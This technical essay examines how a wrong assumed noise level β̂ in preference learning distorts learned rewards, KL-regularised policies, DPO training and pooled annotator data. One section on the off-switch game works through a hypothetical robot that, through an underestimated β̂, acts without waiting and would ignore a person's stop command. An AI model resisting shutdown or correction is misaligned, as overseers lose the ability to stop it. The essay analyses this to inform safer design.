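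A counterexample needs only three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An optimal teacher picks A. With β̂ = 1, the true rewards give this choice a probability of 0.67, while rewards of 4, 2 and 0 give it 0.87. The second set of rewards has the same order and larger gaps, so it fits the teacher's choice better.

Fixing the reward's scale rules out that particular rival, but the proposition still fails. Suppose a reward consists of two weights whose squares sum to 1. The true weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and a rival has 0.96 and −0.28. An optimal teacher answers four questions. In three of them, the better option has one more unit of the first feature. In the fourth, the better option has one more unit of the second feature, and the rival wrongly gives the other option the higher reward.

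| Assumed β̂ | Log-likelihood of true reward | Log-likelihood of rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.01 | −1.82 |
| 3 | −1.13 | −1.36 |

At β̂ = 1, the rival has a higher likelihood than the true reward, even though the teacher made no mistakes. When β̂ is low, contradicting a teacher's choice reduces the rival's likelihood only slightly, and its larger gaps on the three repeated questions more than make up for this. Underestimating β can therefore select a wrong reward, just as overestimating it did in the five-question example. The proposition is guaranteed to hold only at the extremes. At β̂ = 0, all rewards fit equally well. As β̂ grows without bound, and provided there are no ties, the true reward gives the optimal choices a probability approaching 1, which no rival can exceed.

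Another proposition is that the system becomes more confident as β̂ increases. Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the system's beliefs, which is highest when all rewards are equally probable. Their proof compares β̂ = 0, where the teacher's choice has no influence, with the limit of an infinite β̂, where the choice eliminates every reward that ranks another option higher. The proof does not cover the values in between, where confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose two candidate rewards agree with a teacher's choice, one with a gap of 10 and the other with a gap of 0.1. Their probabilities are equal at β̂ = 0, about 66% and 34% at β̂ = 1, and equal again at β̂ = 100, where both predict the choice almost perfectly.

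Once the teacher has made a mistake, though, the warning about overconfidence can be correct. In the five-question example, with equal prior probabilities, the true reward has a probability of 59% at β̂ = 0.5, 32% at β̂ = 2 and only 1% at β̂ = 5, where the system is almost certain of the wrong reward.

According to the remaining proposition, if the teacher makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β̂ increases. The proof establishes an upper bound on this likelihood of exp(−β̂g), where g is how much less the chosen option is worth than the best one. The bound is enough to support the claim when there are two options, because the probability of a mistake then always falls as β̂ rises and approaches the bound. With more options, the probability of a particular mistake can rise before it falls. If three options are worth 2, 1.8 and 0, the chance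 of choosing the second is 33% at β̂ = 0, 42% at β̂ = 1 and 12% at β̂ = 10. A falling likelihood also does not determine which reward is learned, since a rival reward's likelihood may fall faster.

The sound part of the argument is the difference in penalties from the five-question example. A single contradiction can outweigh any fixed number of agreements if β̂ is high enough. As β̂ approaches zero, the answers lose their influence and the system falls back on its prior.

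*I Know What You Meant* (2020) reaches a similar result for a different error, where a robot misjudges which movements a person can demonstrate. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities learns the wrong reward, because it assumes the person could have done better and takes a clumsy movement as a preference. A robot that underestimates the person learns nothing in the worst case. If it believes only one movement was possible, that movement has a probability of 1 under every reward and provides no evidence. Learning nothing may be the safer failure, but it wastes the teacher's effort and leaves the robot with only its starting assumptions.

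### Other tests of a wrong β̂

The asymmetry has some support outside Ghosal and colleagues' grid. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's β and the assumed β independently in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained their system with each assumed β on demonstrations from each teacher. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, using 30 random seeds. In their gridworld experiments, the system starts with a bell-shaped prior over each square's reward, which loosely fixes the scale of the rewards.

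Bajgar and colleagues found that, with few demonstrations, the system did best when it was set to underestimate the teacher's rationality, β. The effect of a wrong value changed as the data grew, but overall it was better to underestimate β slightly than to overestimate it. They measured the difference between the probabilities that the teacher and the learned policy gave to the best action. This difference shows how closely the policy matches the teacher, but not how much reward either kind of error would lose. In their main experiments, they avoided the problem by giving the system the same β that had generated the demonstrations.

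Mikkola and colleagues' method recovers an expert's beliefs as a probability distribution. They kept the assumed noise level constant, with β̂ = 1.28 in the notation used here, and varied the simulated expert's true β from 10 down to 0.2. The experiments used three two-dimensional distributions, shaped like one moon, two moons and a ring. The errors below are average Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability would have to move to turn the learned distribution into the true one.

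| True distribution | β = 10 (β̂ too low) | β = 1.28 (β̂ correct) | β = 0.2 (β̂ too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moon | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Two moons | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Ring | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Mikkola and colleagues conclude that the method is relatively robust. Overestimating β was clearly worse than underestimating it for the single moon, but the two errors were about equally harmful for the other shapes. Even the single-moon result is hard to interpret, because an expert with β = 0.2 provides much less information about these distributions than one with β = 10. Without a run that used the correct β̂ for the noisy expert, it is unclear how much of the extra error came from the wrong assumption. Mikkola and colleagues also note that their fitting procedure does not determine the overall scale well, so other settings, such as the penalty on large network weights, may partly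 mask the effect of β̂.

A wrong noise level may matter less when the system uses it only to choose questions and teachers. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) simulated 20 teachers with β values between 0 and 2, and added a random error of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each β during this selection. The quality of the final policy remained stable. The experiment did not test what happens when the system also uses the wrong β to interpret the answers. All the errors were overestimates, so it also does not show whether underestimates would have a different effect.

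In an earlier experiment by Jeon and colleagues, assuming the true rationality parameter did not always give the lowest expected regret. A simulated person chose between correcting a robot's path and switching the robot off. This choice of feedback type followed a Boltzmann model with its own rationality parameter, and the system interpreted the choice using assumed values of that parameter from 0 to 10. Assuming a deliberate choice did the most harm when the person picked the type at random. If the person's choice was at least moderately rational, a wrong value changed the system's beliefs very little.

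Part of the reason may be how Jeon and colleagues calculated regret. They averaged it over all the rewards the system still considered possible, as if the system picked one at random according to its beliefs and acted on it. Such a system does better by concentrating its beliefs on the leading candidate when that candidate is usually right, and a β̂ above the true value can have this effect. If a system instead makes the best decision given all its beliefs, and its prior and noise model are correct, no β̂ other than the true β can do better on average. Another value may still do better in a particular case. In the five-question example with a teacher of β = 2, a system using β̂ = 0.5 chose correctly 99% of the time when the rival reward was wrong, against 93% for β̂ = 2, but it did worse when the rival was right.

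The size of the error matters too. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies conditions on human behaviour under which the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. Under those conditions, a small error in β̂ causes at most a small error in the learned reward. The paper's conclusion that refining the model will steadily improve the learned reward goes a little too far, because reducing the maximum possible error does not guarantee that the actual error falls with each refinement.

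### When to err on the low side

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that errors in β are harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and rewards of any scale, while Ghosal and colleagues' system had five pieces of feedback and was limited to rewards of unit norm.

The restriction on scale is the more fundamental difference. If the learner can choose any rescaling of a reward and nothing else favours one scale over another, doubling β̂ halves the best-fitting reward, even after only five answers.

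When the reward's scale is fixed, more data does not always correct the error caused by a wrong noise level. Suppose that a reward has two weights whose squares sum to 1, and that the true weights are 0.6 and 0.8. A teacher answers an unlimited number of questions, half testing the first feature alone and half the second. If β = 1 but β̂ = 4, the best-fitting weights are 0.23 and 0.97. The teacher makes more mistakes than β̂ = 4 predicts, so smaller weights would fit the answers better, but the two weights cannot both shrink. The smaller one can shrink a lot with only a modest rise in the larger one. If β = 4 but β̂ = 1, the best-fitting weights are 0.67 and 0.74, which are much closer to the true weights.

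The choice of questions can remove this distortion. If the differences between the options are spread evenly over all directions, the best-fitting weights are 0.6 and 0.8 in both cases. Every unit-norm reward is then equally over- or underconfident on average, so the rewards differ only in how well they agree with the teacher's choices.

The asymmetry can reverse if the system sets an upper limit on the size of the reward instead of fixing it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a wrong β̂ only rescales the learned reward as long as the result stays within the limit. An overestimate shrinks the reward, so it always fits. In the example, if the squares may sum to at most 1, a system with β̂ = 4 and a teacher with β = 1 learns weights of 0.15 and 0.2, which are in the right proportion. An underestimate enlarges the reward. With β =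 4 and β̂ = 1, the system would need weights of 2.4 and 3.2, which exceed the limit, so it learns 0.67 and 0.74 instead, which are not in the right proportion. With ample data and an upper limit of this kind, overestimating β is therefore safer than underestimating it.

Ghosal and colleagues' advice therefore applies more narrowly than its wording implies. It suits a developer who has only a few judgments, cannot estimate β well and has reason to expect serious mistakes from the teacher. The reward's scale must also be fixed, exactly or by a prior, and the developer must need the reward only to choose behaviour, so that its size doesn't matter. Even then, β̂ should be only moderately low, because a value near zero discards the feedback. If the teacher is known to be careful, underestimating β has little benefit and can favour the wrong reward, as the example with four correct answers showed.

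Reward models for language models usually have no fixed scale, although penalties and early stopping limit the scale somewhat. These experiments give little reason to choose a β̂ below 1 for such models, since lowering β̂ would mostly produce larger rewards.

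## How the error reaches the trained policy

A wrong β̂ that only rescales the learned reward does not affect how well the reward model predicts comparisons, but it can still change the trained policy. The rescaling leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the balance between reward and penalty shifts.

### The effective KL coefficient

The size of the shift follows from combining two earlier formulas. Exact training gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(learned reward/λ), and with ample data and a free scale, the learned reward is β/β̂ times the true reward r. Substituting one into the other gives

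π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ_eff), where λ_eff = λβ̂/β.

The developer sets the KL coefficient to λ but gets the policy that a coefficient of λβ̂/β should produce. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answer A or B, A is better by 1, λ is 0.5 and the teacher has β = 0.5.

| Assumed β̂ | Learned gap | Effective KL coefficient | Odds of A to B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
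| 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |

Overestimating the teacher's reliability keeps the policy closer to the starting model than the developer intended. Underestimating it inflates the learned reward, which weakens the relative effect of the penalty for moving away from that model. This reverses the advice for rewards of fixed scale, where a low β̂ was usually the safer error.

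The two errors lower the developer's objective by about the same amount. That objective, the true reward minus λ times the divergence, is 0.717 with the correct β̂, 0.680 with 0.25 and 0.676 with 1. The underestimate is riskier, though, because it moves the policy further and so creates more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which this calculation does not include. In a 2023 study of reward model overoptimization, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rises with the KL divergence and then falls.

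*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses how much divergence a given amount of data can support. In its model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The paper proves that a policy with divergence K, trained on M comparisons, can gain at most s√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}) over the starting model, where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Divergence beyond the logarithmic term does not raise this limit and, the paper warns, risks overoptimization.

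For rewards with this distribution, the formula for λ_eff implies a gain of s²/λ_eff at a divergence of s²/(2λ_eff²), if the learned reward is correct up to scale. Halving β̂ therefore doubles the intended gain but quadruples the divergence. With s = 1 and λ = 0.5, the divergence rises from 2 to 8. Under the bound, pM must be about 3 for the data to support a divergence of 2, and about 1,500 for a divergence of 8. An underestimate is therefore most likely to do damage when few comparisons are relevant to each prompt.

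The derivation assumes exact training. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on inferring players' goals in competitive games, supports the derivation's first step. It finds that assuming the wrong noise level systematically biases the scale of the recovered rewards.

### The same error in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Let c be the coefficient in its loss. Training fits c times the policy's log-ratio gap, ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)), to the teacher's log-odds, βΔ. The gap becomes βΔ/c, as it would with a KL coefficient of c/β. A developer who wants a KL coefficient of λ needs c = λβ, but one who assumes β is 1 sets c = λ. For the teacher in the table, this means using c = 0.5 when the correct value is 0.25, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1.

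Kruzhilov (2026) derives the same relation in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, with the noise scale 1/β in place of β. The paper adds that preference data cannot separate the KL coefficient from the noise scale unless something else fixes the units of reward.

Kruzhilov's experiments also show that the derivation fails when c is small enough. In theory, a smaller c always moves the policy further from the starting model. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, at a fixed learning rate. Lowering c from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final divergence per token from 0.54 to 0.83. At still smaller values of c the divergence fell again, and at the smallest the policy stayed close to the starting model.

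This happens because c also multiplies the gradient, so a small c slows learning. Kruzhilov models training as stopping once the gradient for a pair falls below a tolerance. Under this model, the policy does not change from the starting model if c is less than twice the tolerance, and it changes most when c is about 4.6 times the tolerance. He used plain gradient descent for these runs. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which adjust the step size, partly hide the effect, but it reappears when c is very small. A developer who lowers c to allow for a noisy teacher may therefore also need to raise the learning rate.

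A wrong scale is hard to detect from the training loss. Kruzhilov compared a run at c = 0.01 with one at c = 0.02 and half the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their divergences from the starting model differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

### Repairing one global error

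The formula for λ_eff contains λ and β̂ only as a product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. A developer who tries several values of λ and can tell which gives the best policy therefore also corrects for any error in β̂, without estimating β.

Dividing the learned rewards by their standard deviation, much as Ibarz and colleagues did, also works. Setting a limit on the KL divergence instead of a coefficient, as Aouad and colleagues do in their theory, works too, because the best policy within a fixed limit is the same whatever the scale of the reward.

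A system that samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score does not need to correct for a wrong β̂, since rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) distinguishes finding the best answer from recovering the whole randomised policy. Kang assumes that the model of the teacher is correct and that the best answer leads the others by some minimum margin. The expected loss from picking the top-scoring answer then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons n, while existing guarantees for the whole policy improve only as 1/n. A wrong β̂ widens the gap between the two. In the example with β̂ = 1, unlimited data would identify A as the better answer, but the policy would still fall 0.041 short of the best value of the developer's objective.

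None of these global repairs can correct an error that varies between prompts. Suppose teachers judge answers about cooking with β = 2 and answers about tax with β = 0.5. If the better answer's true reward is higher by 1 in both cases and the system assumes β̂ = 1, it learns reward gaps of 2 and 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the policy favors the better cooking answer by 54.6 to 1 and the better tax answer by 2.7 to 1, when both odds should be 7.4 to 1. Raising λ to 1 corrects the cooking odds but lowers the tax odds to 1.6 to 1. Lowering it to 0.25 corrects the tax odds but raises the cooking odds to almost 3,000 to 1. Dividing all rewards by a single standard deviation or setting an average KL limit leaves the same imbalance, because one learned gap is still four times the other.

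Normalising rewards within each prompt removes this error. Group relative policy optimization, a popular training algorithm, does this by dividing the rewards of the answers sampled for each prompt by their standard deviation. But this also removes real differences between prompts in how much the choice of answer matters. A prompt whose best answer is better than the others by 0.1 then affects training as strongly as one whose best answer is better by 3.

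Some methods deliberately vary the scale from pair to pair. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes a separate DPO coefficient for each pair, based on its content and how reliable the judgment seems. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces 1/β̂ with a factor τ learned for each pair, so the learned gap is τ times the log-odds of the choice. The loss pushes τ to its lower limit for ambiguous pairs and to its upper limit for clear ones. With limits of 0.1 and 5, a 60% preference could yield a gap of 0.04 and a 95% preference a gap of 14.7, whereas the standard loss would give 0.41 and 2.9.

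If teachers followed a Boltzmann model with a single β, exaggerating clear preferences would distort the reward. Hong and colleagues nevertheless report that it produced better policies on simulated robot tasks and with Llama-2 7B. They also found that the reward model with the highest accuracy on comparisons often led to a poor policy. A single β may not have described their data well, or the exaggeration may have helped the later training. Either way, the reward that best describes the teacher may not produce the best policy.

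### Harm from noise and harm from the wrong assumption

Adding mistakes to the labels without changing the training loss usually reduces the information in the labels and, at the same time, makes the error rate assumed in the loss too low.

The gridworld test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has this problem. A robot has to water tomatoes, but its hand-written reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler. The method learns a correction to that function from simulated comparisons, using a loss function that assumes the teacher's noise temperature is 1. The paper reports no drop in performance when the actual temperature rises to 1.1, but a clear drop when it rises to 2. Rescaling may not fully absorb the mismatch either, because the method penalises large corrections to the hand-written reward. The result therefore combines both kinds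 of harm, and it comes from a single small environment.

Aouad and colleagues tested noise that matched the loss's assumption, a Boltzmann model with β = 1. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the source of true rewards and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to select or reweight answers to 128 new prompts. In the noisy condition, drawing labels from the Boltzmann model changed 33.6% of them.

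Even so, the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 95% of the variation, compared with 99% for noiseless labels. Additional data therefore still helped despite random mistakes at the assumed level. These figures describe the shape of the growth but do not measure how much the noise reduced the reward.

The noiseless condition was the mismatched one, since its teacher never erred (β = ∞) while the loss assumed β̂ = 1. But Aouad and colleagues chose the optimisation strength that gave the highest true reward for each reward model. This tuning hides an error of scale, so their experiment provides little evidence of what a wrong β̂ would do at a fixed KL coefficient.

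Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, come closer to separating the two harms. They flipped labels at random, so the wrong assumption concerns a flip rate ε instead of β. One of the methods they tested, rDPO, corrects the loss for a known flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss for each pair as

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

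In simulations with a linear reward, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the learned and true preference directions, which does not depend on scale. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped, the average angle was 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees) for both plain DPO and rDPO, compared with 0.150 for a fit to unflipped labels. Relative error, which also counts errors of scale, was 0.632 for plain DPO and 0.406 for rDPO. In this setting, the flips made the learned direction less accurate under both methods, and ignoring them, as plain DPO does, added mainly an error of scale, which a different KL coefficient could largely correct.

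Assuming noise that is absent can also increase the error. When no labels were flipped, plain DPO had a relative error of 0.162, while rDPO with a positive assumed flip rate had a relative error of 0.445.

Luo and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. A separate reward model compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The table shows win rates, so 50% means the two models were judged equally good.

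| Method | Flip rate given? | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | Yes | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| cDPO | Yes | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| RW-DPO | No | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO | No | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |

At a flip rate of 10%, plain DPO loses 4.1 points, and using the true flip rate in rDPO recovers 3.5 of them. At 30%, plain DPO loses 15.5 points and rDPO recovers only 5.5. By this comparison, the wrong assumption about the flip rate causes most of the harm at 10%, while the noise itself causes most of it at 30%. The correction also magnifies chance errors in a limited dataset, because at ε = 0.3 it multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss for the reversed label.

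cDPO fails even when the flip rate is known, because it adds the loss for the reversed label with weight ε instead of subtracting it. Suppose teachers would prefer A 88% of the time without flips, a log-odds of 2. Flipping 30% of the labels reduces this to 65%, a log-odds of 0.63. The extra smoothing in cDPO reduces the fitted preference again, to 56%, a log-odds of 0.24. For this pair, plain DPO trains as if the KL coefficient were about three times as large, and cDPO as if it were about eight times as large.

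All these runs used the same DPO coefficient, 0.01, so part of the harm may come from a scale error that tuning the coefficient would have fixed. The evidence on cDPO is also mixed. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which made the chance of a flipped label depend on the pair, found that both cDPO and rDPO were more robust to flipped labels than plain DPO.

The last two methods in the table use the model's predictions to identify unreliable labels. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with those predictions. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead treats each label as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied, with proportions that depend on the predictions. Both methods beat DPO trained on unflipped labels, so the 10 points that rDPO failed to recover can be recovered despite the noise.

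Some of their benefit may come from a general change in how strongly the labels affect training, and not from finding the mistakes. They also won 52.8% and 53.8% of comparisons when nobody had flipped any labels, though perhaps because UltraFeedback already contained mistakes. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and correct labels, yet did as well as RW-DPO, which concentrated them on flipped ones.

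### Deferring to human correction

The assumed noise level also affects whether a robot has reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a robot with a plan of uncertain value. The robot can carry out the plan, shut down, or wait for a person who may switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 1 and a 30% chance that it is worth −1, while shutting down is worth 0. Carrying out the plan is worth 0.4 on average. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.7, because the person stops the plan exactly when it is harmful. A Boltzmann person makes the right decision with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−β)), so waiting is worth 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3. Waiting is better than carrying out the plan only if q exceeds 0.7, which requires a β above 0.85.

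If the person has β = 2, they decide correctly 88% of the time and waiting is worth 0.58. A robot that assumes β̂ = 0.5 estimates this value at only 0.32, less than the 0.4 it expects from acting immediately, so it carries out the plan without waiting. It would also ignore a stop command if it could, because it would still put the chance that the plan is good at 59%, when the correct figure is 24%. The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the person has β = 0.5 and the robot assumes 2, it waits and gets 0.32 instead of 0.4, but the person keeps control.

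Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose keeping the robot uncertain about its objective. In the example, a robot that is 55% sure of its plan should wait for anyone with a β above 0.2, while one that is 95% sure should wait only if β is above 2.9. Uncertainty therefore leaves room for error in β̂, but this room shrinks as the robot learns.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) points out that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. It suggests that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) objects that the incentive to obey disappears if the designers specify the robot's model wrongly. Carey argues for systems whose obedience to shutdown commands requires less of the system to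 be correct, such as only one small, verified component.

The scale ambiguity limits the problem if the robot learned the stakes from the same person's choices, using the same β̂. Halving β̂ then doubles the estimated stakes and leaves their product unchanged, so the robot still predicts the person's mistakes correctly and waits when it should. The error matters when the stakes come from another source, such as a designer's prior beliefs. It also matters when waiting carries a fixed penalty. In that case the dangerous direction reverses, because overestimating β shrinks the learned stakes, and the robot may decide that consulting the person is not worth the delay.

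## Teachers, questions and kinds of feedback with different noise levels

A wrong β̂ can be harmless only if the same β applies to every judgment, which is rarely true in real projects. Freedman and colleagues point out that annotation platforms mix crowdworkers with domain experts, who differ in knowledge and attention. Assuming a single value can then make the worse of two answers look better.

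### How a pooled fit reverses a ranking

Suppose A, B and C are answers to the same prompt. Only novices, with β = 0.5, compare A with C. Only experts, with β = 2, compare B with C.

| Answer | True lead over C | Teachers | Share who prefer it to C | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Novices | 73% | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | Experts | 95% | 3 |

A pooled fit with β̂ = 1 treats the log-odds as reward gaps, so it scores A at 1 and B at 3. The reward model therefore rates B higher by 2, although A's true reward is higher by 0.5. Changing β̂ divides both scores by the same number, so B still scores higher. Collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't help, because the model already predicts both percentages exactly. With a KL coefficient of 1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the trained policy would favour B by 7.4 to 1, when it should favour A by 1.6 to 1.

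Direct comparisons of A with B would reveal the conflict, but whether they correct the ranking depends on who makes them. Suppose teachers now judge all three pairs equally often. If experts compare A with B, they choose A 73% of the time, and the pooled fit correctly ranks A (1.88) above B (1.49). If novices compare them, they choose A 56% of the time, and the fit still ranks B (1.75) above A (1.60), even though most of the teachers who saw both answers preferred A.

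This kind of reversal happens because different teachers judge different pairs. A developer who sensibly sends difficult comparisons to specialists and easy ones to crowdworkers creates this pattern.

### Why a mixed group is not one noisier teacher

Sending each comparison to a randomly chosen teacher removes the link between pairs and teachers, but the group still does not behave like one teacher with an intermediate β. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley-Terry teachers need not fit any single Bradley-Terry model.

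Their proof uses a property of cycles. For any one Boltzmann teacher,

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A).

Both sides of the equation have the same numerator, exp(β(r_A + r_B + r_C)), and the same three denominators, so they are equal. Averaging the probabilities of two different teachers generally breaks this equality. In the counterexample that Shirali and colleagues suggest, half the population assigns three answers rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other half assigns 1, 2 and 4. With the averaged probabilities, the two products are 0.0478 and 0.0491.

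Their example mixes people with different rewards, but the argument also applies to people who share a reward and differ in β. Because of the scale ambiguity, a teacher with β = 0.5 makes the same choices as one with β = 1 and rewards half as large. The table shows an equal mixture of the earlier novices and experts.

| True gap | Novices correct | Experts correct | Group correct | Group log-odds | Log-odds per unit of gap |
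|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4.70 | 0.59 |

For a single Boltzmann teacher, the last column would be constant and equal to β. For this group, it starts at the average β of 1.25 and falls towards the novices' 0.5, because the novices make nearly all the mistakes at large gaps. The log-odds also don't add up across gaps. Two steps of 1 should give log-odds of 2.21, but the group's log-odds for a gap of 2 are only 1.79.

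A developer could look for this discrepancy in real data, but detecting it at two standard errors would take roughly 400 comparisons of each of the three pairs, and many data sets contain each pair only once. Finding the discrepancy would also not identify its cause, since a teacher who sometimes answers at random produces a similar pattern.

Assigning teachers to pairs at random preserves the order of individual answers. Shirali and colleagues show that, with ample data, a pooled fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random teacher prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. If all teachers share a reward and the same mixture of teachers judges every pair, a better answer always has a higher chance of winning, so the Borda count ranks the answers correctly.

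The pooled fit can distort the distances between outcomes. If three outcomes are worth 4, 1 and 0 and the mixed group compares each pair equally often, the pooled fit gives them rewards of about 3.11, 1.02 and 0. The middle outcome moves from 25% to 33% of the way up the scale, so the learned rewards can misrank gambles, as they did with the teacher who sometimes answered at random.

Even the ranking of answers becomes unreliable if teachers also disagree about what is good. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of user in which halving everyone's β reverses the pooled ranking of two answers.

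One response is to model the mixture explicitly, as *MiCRo* (2025) does by representing a population as several Bradley-Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt. Its components differ in their rewards, so a noisier group could appear as a component with the same reward on a smaller scale. But anonymous data limit what such a model can learn. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over separate comparisons, cannot in general recover how much a reward gap varies between annotators.

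Knowing which judgments came from the same person helps. At a true gap of 1, two randomly chosen members of the mixed group both pick the better answer 56.5% of the time. One randomly chosen member who judges the same two answers twice, with independent mistakes, picks the better one both times 58.2% of the time. The difference equals the variance across teachers in their chance of choosing correctly.

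### Whether β belongs to the person, the question or both

Giving each teacher a separate β would fix the novice and expert example, but only if people are equally reliable on every subject. In their work on dual active learning, Liu and colleagues set out three models of increasing generality:

- All teachers share one β on all questions, which is the usual assumption.
- Each teacher has a separate β that stays the same on all questions.
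- Each teacher has a separate β for each category of question.

Each model is a special case of the next. The last one might be necessary if, for example, a lawyer has β = 2 on legal questions and 0.5 on medical ones, while a nurse has the opposite values. With equal numbers of questions from each field, a model with one β per person would treat the two people as about equally reliable. If the nurse compares A with C on a legal question and the lawyer compares B with C, the full reversal described earlier occurs again. A separate β for each subject would not help either, because both people would get the same value for legal questions.

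The extra detail requires much more data. Liu and colleagues applied their most general model to PRISM, which records who gave each judgment. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, which makes 308 values of β for 42,306 comparisons, or about 137 comparisons per value. The "teachers" in this analysis are therefore groups of people, and the analysis doesn't show differences within a group.

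They also set every group's β on the first topic to 1 so that the model would have a unique solution. Fixing one of the 308 values would have been enough to set the scale, and fixing 14 adds the assumption that all groups are equally reliable on that topic. The fit therefore still pools their judgments there. Their main experiments compare ways of choosing data and do not test which of the three models describes annotators best.

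In *Position*, a paper about whether annotations reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for the sources of inconsistency. They used PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected from the same number of ratings drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme were about as scattered as their ratings in general.

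Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to predict this ratio from 14 characteristics, including age, education, income, politics and psychological measures. None had a significant effect at the 5% level. Of the variance that these characteristics did not explain, 11% came from differences between people, 51% from differences between themes, and 37% from neither. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait that developers could predict in advance.

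The result is good evidence against screening annotators by demographic group, but weaker evidence that β depends on the question rather than the person. Dividing by each person's own baseline removes the differences in overall noisiness that a personal β describes, so the small share of variation attributed to people is partly a product of the measure. The ratio also counts real differences between prompts as inconsistency. A careful person should give scattered ratings to a theme that contains both mild and severe prompts, so some of the variation between themes may come from the prompts.

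Another part of the study avoids this second problem by comparing ratings of prompts with the same meaning. For three such pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In PRISM, where some people rated the same exchange more than once, one annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify such cases as non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion. They selected the PRISM cases for their inconsistency, so these do not show how common the problem is. The cases do suggest that the content of a question can make anyone's rating noisy.

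The evidence does not settle which model is right. To settle this, a study would need the same people to judge repeated questions with comparable reward gaps on several subjects. Otherwise, everyone may seem unreliable on a topic simply because the answers are similar in quality, since the data determine only β times the gap.

### Choosing whom to ask

A system that knows how its teachers differ can use that knowledge to choose which one to ask. The most reliable teacher is not always the best choice, because mistakes help to reveal the size of a gap. With the novices and experts above, an expert's answer is more informative about the size of a gap until the gap reaches about 2.2, after which a novice's is. The system must know the novice's β to benefit from this.

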